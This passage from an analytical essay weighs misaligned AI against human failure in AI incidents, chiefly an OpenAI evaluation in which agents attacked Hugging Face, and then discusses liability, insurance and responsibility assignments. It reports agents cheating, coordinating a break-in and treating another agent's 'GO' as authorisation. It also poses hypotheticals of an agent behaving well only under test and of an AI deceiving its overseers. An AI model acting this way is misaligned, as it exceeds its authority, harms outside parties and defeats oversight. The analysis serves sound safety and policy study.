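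Townhall, a conservative American website, describes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that also called the incident mainly a human failure. In Townhall's retelling, engineers watched the model exploit a weakness and let it continue because they wanted to see what it could do. This does not match OpenAI's technical report, in which staff let an evaluation continue after the June alert but did not notice the July break-in until it was over. Letting known rule-breaking continue is serious even if no one watched the attack.

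Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* compares the agents to a child who works out a hotel's Wi-Fi password from a room number and a guest's surname. Nobody would say the child escaped containment. The column, by Anika Collier Navaroli, recommends the Associated Press's advice that journalists explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. This is good advice for investigators too. But if the child had used a stranger's name and room number, his parents might blame the hotel for its weak password and still want to talk to him about using it.

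"Rogue" suggests that an agent had a motive and broke with the people in charge of it. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* cites the researcher Eryk Salvaggio, who argues that such words, including "deceptive" and "scheming", can assume intentions that the behaviour does not establish. "Misaligned" only compares what a system did with what its developers and users intended, so even an agent with no inner life could be misaligned. Nguyen and colleagues are right that people produced the agents' behaviour, but people also produce results they do not want, and "misaligned" describes one kind of unwanted result.

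OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points to both misaligned AI and human failure. It says that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and warns of dangerous actions "that no human directed". It also says that the incident should never have occurred, and that monitoring OpenAI already used on many training runs was not switched on for these evaluations.

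Nguyen and colleagues have a better case about which evidence is public. METR's report left out OpenAI's response, and OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons and postpones its review of how staff responded to earlier warnings. The public can therefore read what individual agents wrote while planning the attack, but has not been told who approved the resumption on 7 July. An inquiry that used only these documents would learn much more about the model than about the managers.

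The lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar told The Indian Express that companies describe a system as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but as only a tool that an operator misused when the harm is mundane. The accounts that Amazon and OpenAI gave of their incidents fit this pattern, though they don't show either company switching between the two descriptions. An investigator can test whether a company does this by comparing what it has told customers, courts and reporters about the same product.

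Other commentators accept parts of both explanations. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, wrote that the system was only trying to cheat on a test and had not set itself a goal or tried to take over anything, but that nobody can guarantee future systems will not do similar things. A former member of OpenAI's safety staff, in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, criticised the company's response to three alarms. He also observed that none of the roughly 1,200 agents had reported the others to OpenAI, and concluded that AI has not become sentient but is also not "simply a tool of its wielder".

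### What replacing the managers leaves in place

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues bluntly for human failure as the explanation. He compares using long-running AI agents to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog in the hope that it will tidy the garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars, he argues, nobody would say it had gone rogue, and the owner should admit that dogs are unpredictable and that attaching something dangerous to one was stupid.

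Newport is right about the owner. But suppose the dog also bites, and the owner learns his lesson, throws away the trimmer, and gives the dog to a family with children. The family attaches nothing to the dog, and it still bites a child. A full account of the first incident would have included the dog's temperament as well as the owner's mistake.

The most important reply an alignment researcher can make is that if the grid company dismisses the managers who turned on automatic execution, the agent will still have whatever tendency produced the unsafe command. Every copy the developer has sold to other companies will have it too. Managers there may be more careful, but they have no reason to look for the tendency if the inquiry blamed bad management in one control room.

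OpenAI's findings support this reply. Training had rewarded the agents for cheating, probing and using improvised message channels, and they brought these habits to the evaluation. OpenAI also admits that the habit to remove is hard to define, since users often want the model to find a clever shortcut. New managers could not remove these habits from that model by running the next test more strictly.

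The hundredfold drop in OpenAI's later test came from changing only the instructions and software around the model, so a defender of the human explanation could argue that conditions matter more than habits. That argument is strong for a single agent but weaker when there are many. If only a hundredth of the roughly 700 agents had joined the attack, seven would still have taken part, and one agent that finds a way in can share it with others.

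### Replacing the AI, then the grant

The following test is proposed here as a way of telling the two explanations apart. It is a thought experiment that no court or agency has adopted, and it has two steps:

1. Replace the AI with a well-aligned one that has the same skills, tools and authority. Would the disaster still have happened?
2. Put the original AI back and replace the authority it was given with a prudent grant. Would the disaster still have happened?

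Both replacements need limits. The well-aligned AI tries to do what its developers and users intend, keeps within its authority, and stops or asks when it cannot do a task properly. It knows no more than the original AI did, because comparing the original with a perfect replacement would make every honest mistake look like misalignment.

A prudent grant of authority is the one a careful institution would have made with the evidence it had or could reasonably have obtained. It includes monitoring and someone who is able and willing to stop the system. It still gives the AI some power. If prudence required giving it none, every disaster would look like human failure, because a powerless AI cannot harm anyone.

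| | A prudent grant would have prevented the disaster | A prudent grant would not have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| **A well-aligned AI would have prevented it** | Misalignment and the careless grant were both but-for causes | Misalignment is the explanation |
| **A well-aligned AI would not have prevented it** | The careless grant is the explanation | Make both replacements together |

In the last case, either problem may have been enough to cause the disaster on its own, like automatic execution and the operator's approval. If making both replacements together would have prevented the disaster, both problems explain it. If not, the investigator should look for another cause, such as an outside attack or bad luck.

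### Four versions of the blackout

The original grid case does not say why the agent issued the unsafe command, and the result depends on the reason.

Suppose the developer's training rewarded cheap electricity so heavily that the agent learned to overload lines, even though it had accurate figures for their limits. The blackout would have been prevented if the agent had been aligned well enough to stay within those limits, or if the company using it had been prudent enough to demand the test results, notice the unsafe commands and require approval for the agent's actions. Misaligned AI and human failure are therefore both correct explanations.

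Now suppose the agent was trying to respect the limits but relied on a poor forecast of demand. A well-aligned agent with the same skills would have made the same mistake. A prudent grant of authority would still have prevented the blackout, because someone would have checked the command. In this case the careless grant explains the blackout, and better research into what AI systems aim at would not have prevented it.

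In a third version, the company takes every reasonable precaution, but the agent has learned to recognise when it is being tested. It behaves perfectly during two years of testing, then cuts corners once it controls the real network, in ways the safety checks do not catch. Giving the agent control was prudent on all the evidence available, so misalignment is the explanation. The company has a good excuse. Whether the developer has one depends on how it trained the agent and whether it looked for this kind of behaviour.

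The careful grid case is the fourth. The company had already been prudent in granting authority to the AI, and a well-aligned agent with the same skills would presumably have issued the same command when it met the same unfamiliar combination of faults. The blackout was a misfortune, because replacing the company with a prudent one or the AI with a well-aligned one would not have prevented it.

Engineers could tell the first version from the second by running the agent again with a correct forecast. If the agent still overloads the line, the forecast was not the main problem.

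### The test applied to Hugging Face

A well-aligned model with the same hacking skills would have given up on the impossible tasks, or reported that it could not solve them, and left Hugging Face alone. This is nearly true by definition, because the agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI also provides some evidence for it, reporting that some agents read the message board, decided that what they saw was unethical and refused to take part. They had much the same tools and access as the others, so the situation did not force any agent to join.

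An agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it noted that its task did not cover someone else's real infrastructure, and it paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second agent had no more right than it did to authorise anything. Ash made a similar mistake when it accepted a stranger's approval to reset its mail setup.

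In the second step, we return to the original model but suppose that OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July more carefully. OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Some of this is hindsight, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since then, and an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. But a prudent grant of authority would have included an order to stop at the next sign of escape. OpenAI could also have waited until it had isolated the agents much better. Either precaution would probably have prevented the break-in.

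Both misaligned AI and human failure caused the incident, and each side in the dispute over "rogue" agents is right about one of them. Ordinary precautions could have stopped it, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, but that does not show that the agents' tendencies were unimportant. OpenAI is right to call the behaviour misaligned, though this does not make the resumption any more reasonable.

The test cannot show who is to blame for the misalignment, so a finding of misalignment never clears the developer by itself. The test also separates people's choices from the model's behaviour more sharply than they are separated in practice. For example, instructions that tell an agent to stay within bounds are part of how people deploy it, but they work by changing what the model does. It is reasonable to count these instructions as part of the grant of authority, because the institution can change them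 in an afternoon without retraining the model.

The test also explains only one disaster at a time. Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, which suggests that OpenAI's choices in July were not unusual. If several companies would have given an AI the same authority just as carelessly, making one of them more careful would have protected Hugging Face that month but left the general risk almost unchanged. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural approach is better for addressing that general risk.

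### What each explanation leads people to fix

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point, the Indian Express reports. They would address weak containment with stronger security and badly specified objectives with better alignment. They think the case for slowing down AI development becomes much stronger only if systems start to defeat serious attempts to control them. Both had been sceptical that more capable models would escape human control. After the summer's incidents, they conceded that companies had neglected basic precautions more than they expected, and that agents had become better at exploiting the resulting weaknesses.

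| | If the model was misaligned | If the grant was careless | If competition pushed everyone to take the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | Research into how training produces bad habits and how to detect them | Security, monitoring and staff who can stop the system | Regulators with enough money and expertise |
| **Law** | Duties to report dangerous tendencies and withdraw models that have them | Liability for institutions that skip basic precautions | The same limits for all competitors |
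| **Repair** | Retrain or withdraw every copy and warn other customers | Narrow the permissions and change who may widen them | Change the deadlines and rewards that made caution costly |

OpenAI's response covered the first two columns. The company is training models to recognise broken tasks and stop, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It also expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The training would help anyone who later uses the model, but the alert rule helps only while OpenAI is running it.

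Legislators face the same choice. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for harm their agents do, even if nobody intended it and even during internal testing. A company would then have a reason to fix the problem whether it lay in the model or in the authority people gave the model. But liability applies only after someone has discovered the harm and traced it to the company. Küsters, who finds gaps in both alignment and control, notes that the United States has no federal requirement to report on models or incidents inside a developer. Without one, when a company finds a dangerous behavior in training, others that train their models in similar ways may not learn of it.

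If an inquiry overlooks misalignment, every copy of the model keeps the same tendency, and thousands of customers may be exposed at once. If it instead overlooks that people gave the AI authority carelessly, the institution may buy a better model and go on ignoring alarms. Ignoring alarms can do serious harm even without misaligned AI, as it did when the Post Office ruined hundreds of people.

An inquiry may take years to decide between the explanations, and the people running the system cannot wait that long. Some steps make sense under either explanation. In the first days after a blackout, the grid company can switch off automatic execution, and the developer can warn its other customers and keep an unaltered copy of the model for testing.

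## Assigning responsibility before the authority is given

A judgment against the grid company would come years after the blackout, so liability prevents a disaster only if companies expect to pay and take care in advance. The US government is counting on this. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. American law has not settled whether the developer or the deployer would pay. The threat of a lawsuit can make companies careful about ordinary accidents, but it is much less effective for catastrophes.

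### Why liability after the event fails

Courts could not enforce an award for a large enough disaster. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that either the award would bankrupt the company or the disaster would be disruptive enough to stop the legal system from working. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of a longer article, includes the extreme case of human extinction, after which nobody can sue. In lesser catastrophes, there may be too many victims for the courts to hear their cases within their lifetimes, or the relatives who would have sued may also be dead. Joint and several liability would help only a little, and Weil estimates that it would raise the largest harm anyone could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

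Because a company cannot lose more than it has, it also has too little reason to prevent losses larger than its assets. For example, the independent check on the grid agent's commands cuts the yearly chance of the blackout from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. If the developer would owe the whole loss but had only $0.5 billion, it would have too little reason to add the check.

| | For everyone | For the developer |
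|---|---|---|
| Loss in a blackout | $4 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without the check | $8 million | $1 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the check | $0.8 million | $0.1 million |
| Yearly benefit of the check | $7.2 million | $0.9 million |
| Yearly cost of the check | $2 million | $2 million |

The check is worth $5.2 million a year more than it costs, but paying for it would leave the developer $1.1 million a year worse off. The developer would break even on the check only if it had about $1.1 billion to lose. Doubling the damages would not change its decision, because it could not pay them; economists call such a company judgment-proof.

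Shareholders are protected too, because limited liability means they can lose only what they invested. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, argues that this protection rests on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. Nobody can compensate for an existential catastrophe, so the piece calls for licensing, independent testing and legal power to stop a system in advance. The piece is about Anthropic, which was reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. A company that size could pay for the damage from many blackouts and would fall short only in much larger disasters. But its valuation is not cash, and its shares might collapse just when it had to pay its victims.

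### Charging for near misses

Weil wants courts to award damages for the risk of uninsurable catastrophes before they happen. If an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused such a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to cover the larger risk.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from the humans and the weaker AI system that oversee it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill.

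1. Each of 100 participants suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million.
2. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, which would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion.
3. The court awards the $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

A developer that expected such judgments would have to count the catastrophe among its costs, even though no court could make it pay for the catastrophe itself.

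American law makes this difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation. Weil knows of no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. In his example, they are 200 times the compensation. The limit in the Tesla case, three times the compensation, would allow $30 million, or 1.5% of the punitive damages in his example. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

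Someone would also have to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did beforehand because it has seen how the system failed. That is a fair reply, but if a jury mistakenly said 2% instead of 0.2%, the developer would owe another $18 billion.

The sum also matches the risk only if every deployment this dangerous leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, developers can expect to pay a tenth of what the risk costs everyone else. A court could multiply the award by ten to make up for this, but $20 billion might bankrupt the developer, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

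Weil recognises that developers have little to fear from damages for near misses if they think near misses are unlikely. He also recognises that they might train a system to avoid the small harms that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the award partly on whether preventing the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a case for this approach, because the harm was limited but the agents had knowingly attacked an outside company. To set the damages, a jury would have to estimate how likely similar agents were to do something far worse. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make that estimate, and Weil has encouraged AI safety researchers to develop one.

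### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. A developer could deploy a system only if an insurer sold it an affordable policy or investors put up enough capital to do without one. An insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the system, unlike an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays.

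In the grid case, this would make the check worth buying. A fair premium for full cover would equal everyone's combined expected yearly loss, so the developer would save $7.2 million in premiums by spending $2 million on the check.

Insurers care only about harm for which their customers are liable, so Weil combines insurance with strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. Rhode Island legislators have considered versions of this. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly, a 2025 bill that Weil supported would make developers liable for harm to people who were not using the system. It would make exceptions if the user was negligent or intended harm, or if the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same task.

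A 2026 bill, H 8052, would make developers strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of how careful they were. Gilrein (2026), testifying for the industry group TechNet, objected that strict liability typically applies to inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. The objection is reasonable when applied to a writing assistant but weaker when applied to an agent that controls a power network.

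Insurers would struggle to price events that have never happened. By the rule of three, ten years without a catastrophe show only that the yearly risk is probably below about 30%. An insurer would have to rely on experts, and if one put the yearly risk at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 5,000, the fair premiums based on their estimates would differ tenfold.

The panel that Keith reported on raised two further difficulties: the technology changes quickly, and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Suppose an insurer covers 100 grid companies, each with a 1 in 500 chance each year of a $4 billion blackout. Its expected cost is $800 million a year. If the companies use unrelated agents, the insurer will seldom face two claims in one year. If they all use the same agent, one flaw could produce $400 billion in claims in a single night. Insurers have limited assets too, so in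 that case compulsory insurance would only move the problem from the developer to the insurer.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that insurers are already retreating from AI. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would be a partial remedy. Insurers would probably learn more about the size of a loss than about its likelihood, but they could find out how many of their customers depend on the same model.

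### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for nuclear accidents

The nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, because an accident could cost more than any electricity company or insurer could pay. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability and settles in advance who pays up to that limit. Reactor owners must accept liability for all nuclear damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to spend years arguing over whether the owner or a supplier was at fault.

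The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts for a single accident at a commercial reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, about $7.9 million per reactor | About $0.75 billion |
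| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The total is $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with the surcharge. Owners pay the retrospective premiums only if an accident uses up the primary insurance. They then pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full premiums would take more than six years. Because an accident at one plant can cost every owner money, each has a reason to care how carefully the others operate.

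The arrangement paid out quickly at Three Mile Island. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and asked them to return what they did not spend, and the families sent back several thousand dollars. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million. No American accident has yet used up the primary insurance, so nobody knows how well the second layer would work.

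Critics call the limit a subsidy, because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused over $90 billion in damage to the public. The liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Taxpayers would have to cover the other $42 billion or more, or victims would not be compensated for it. Taxpayers already bear this risk, but they see no cost until there is an accident. At the Department of Energy's own nuclear facilities, the government can cover its contractors' entire liability, currently up to $16.6 billion.

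Weil opposes this model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to do that for AI systems of any capability, so developers should keep bearing the risk of the worst disasters. This argument is strongest for the richest developers, because a limit on liability would spare them losses they could afford to pay. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer with $0.5 billion can pay, so an industry fund of several billion dollars would leave its victims better off.

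But an AI fund would have fewer contributors. To match the $15 billion from 95 reactors, six large developers would each have to pay $2.5 billion, possibly while several of them were in difficulty because of the same flaw.

### Blame for a risk that did no harm

Suppose two grid companies turn on automatic execution for an AI agent without asking for the test results. One has a blackout. The other has a mild winter with no blackout and replaces its agent in the spring. Compulsory insurance would charge both companies for the risk, but only the first would owe damages. It is less obvious whether the second company is also to blame.

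Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this problem moral luck in the 1970s. People blame a careless driver who kills a child more than an equally careless driver who gets home safely, even though neither driver controlled the difference in outcome. If people deserve blame only for what they control, both drivers deserve the same blame, yet only the first has a death to answer for.

Michael Zimmerman's solution is that both companies are equally to blame, but the first is to blame for more things. An investigator can therefore judge each company's decision by what it knew at the time, and record the blackout as one more thing the first company must answer for.

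The second company wronged the people it put at risk, even though it harmed nobody. Similarly, someone who points a revolver with one bullet in it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger wrongs the stranger, even if the gun does not fire and the stranger never finds out. Not every risk is a wrong, as the careful grid case shows. A company is to blame for imposing a catastrophic risk if it was careless or lacked a good enough reason, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

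Judging by outcomes is especially misleading for rare disasters. If 1,000 companies each take an unjustified 1 in 1,000 risk, we should expect about one disaster, and the other companies may cite their clean records as proof that they were careful. If people assigned blame only after harm occurred, they could never assign it for a disaster that killed everyone.

The law already punishes some risky acts, such as drunk driving, even when they cause no harm. Police can measure a driver's blood alcohol, but a company's careless decision may stay hidden in its files unless a regulator has the power to inspect them.

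### Who experts think should act

Knowing who was supposed to prevent a risk helps us judge a company for taking it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible seven types of party were for addressing each of 24 AI risks. Between rounds, they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own, a procedure called the Delphi method.

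For most risks, the median responsibility rating was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. It was only 2 or 3 for members of the public affected by AI, although experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Experts also gave companies that deploy AI moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that sharing responsibility among so many parties can create an accountability sink. They would leave the main responsibility with developers and governments and treat the others as additional layers of defence.

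These ratings are consistent with holding the grid company mainly responsible for turning on automatic execution. The experts were rating broad risks such as cyberattacks, which a developer can reduce for all its customers at once, rather than one company's decision about one setting.

The ratings also combined whether a party should act, whether it can, and whether it contributes to the harm, which can have different answers. For example, a regulator with a duty to act but no engineers may need a larger budget more than blame. The experts were not a representative sample, since 79% came from Europe or North America and some had volunteered. They rated only the risks they knew about, so some risks had as few as 34 raters.

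### The written assignment

Before an institution gives an AI system any power, it can write down who will be responsible for that power. British banks have done something similar since 2016, when regulators began requiring a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. The table shows part of an assignment of responsibility for the grid case.

| Power | Who is responsible | What they can do | Records | Who pays for harm |
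|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue switching commands | The developer's head of safety | Retrain or withdraw the agent | Test results, with proof that the company received them | The developer and its insurer |
| Run commands without approval | The company's head of operations | Turn this off at once without asking anyone | Every change to the setting, with the evidence behind it | The company and its insurer |
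| Change relay settings | Nobody has accepted this | | | The agent does not get this power |

The person or body responsible has to accept the responsibility, which should cover only what they can do themselves. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) starts from the rule that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." So the head of operations cannot promise that the AI will respect the line limits, but she can promise to read the incident reports every week and to turn off automatic execution if they describe a dangerous command. If a board makes the decision, its minutes should record how each member voted. If the person responsible leaves, the AI's authority should lapse until someone else accepts responsibility for it.

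Burgess holds whoever accepts and uses what others supply mainly responsible, and says that an AI agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it. This view fits the case of the grid company, which was free to refuse the agent, but it would be too lenient towards a developer that hid its test results.

To carry out that responsibility, the head of operations needs prompt information about the agent, permission to restrict it, and enough trained staff to run the network without it. Cutting those staff later would change the assignment, so the company should have to approve it again.

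Ordinary software logs are poor evidence. Du and Chen point out that these logs exist for debugging and do not establish who wrote an entry, the order of the entries, or whether any are missing. They cite a benchmark in which language models judged such logs. The best methods identified the agent at fault 53.5% of the time and the faulty step 14.2% of the time. In Audita, the developer, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same digital fingerprint of the record, so they could detect any change to it. A company could record human decisions in the same way, including who widened the agent's permissions and what evidence they had seen.

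The assignment of responsibility should include an estimate of the largest plausible loss and say where the money would come from. The developer's $0.5 billion and the company's $3.5 billion would just cover the $4 billion blackout. If the company gave the agent control of a second region and the possible loss doubled, $4 billion would be uncovered. The company would then have to buy more insurance, join an industry fund or keep the agent out of the second region. If an insurer refuses to cover a power, the victims might have to bear the loss. The refusal doesn't prove that the power is too dangerous, because insurers also avoid risks they cannot price.

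### When the named person has no real power

A written assignment can also create a moral crumple zone. Suppose the grid company appoints an AI accountability officer and lists her as responsible for each of the agent's powers. She gets a monthly summary of the agent's performance. She can recommend turning off automatic execution, but only the operations director can turn it off, and his bonus depends on the money it saves. After the blackout, the company tells reporters that she was responsible for the agent.

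Burgess observes that people are instinctively tempted to look for a human scapegoat, and this company has chosen one in advance. Taking the job may have made the officer answerable for the blackout, but not to blame for it.

The five conditions for judging an operator can help prevent this if the company checks them before the handover, while there is still time to give her whatever she lacks. One test is a drill in which she switches the agent off on an ordinary afternoon without telling her superiors. The company can then see whether the agent stops, whether the staff can manage without it, and whether anyone punishes her for the lost savings. The company can also review her past decisions. If she has never delayed or refused anything in three years, there may have been nothing to refuse, or she may have learned that refusing was pointless.

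The document should also name anyone who can overrule the officer, and that person should have to sign and give reasons each time he does so. In this company, the operations director's name belongs beside automatic execution, because he is the one who can turn it off. The officer should be responsible only for the quality of her advice and for whether she gave it in time.
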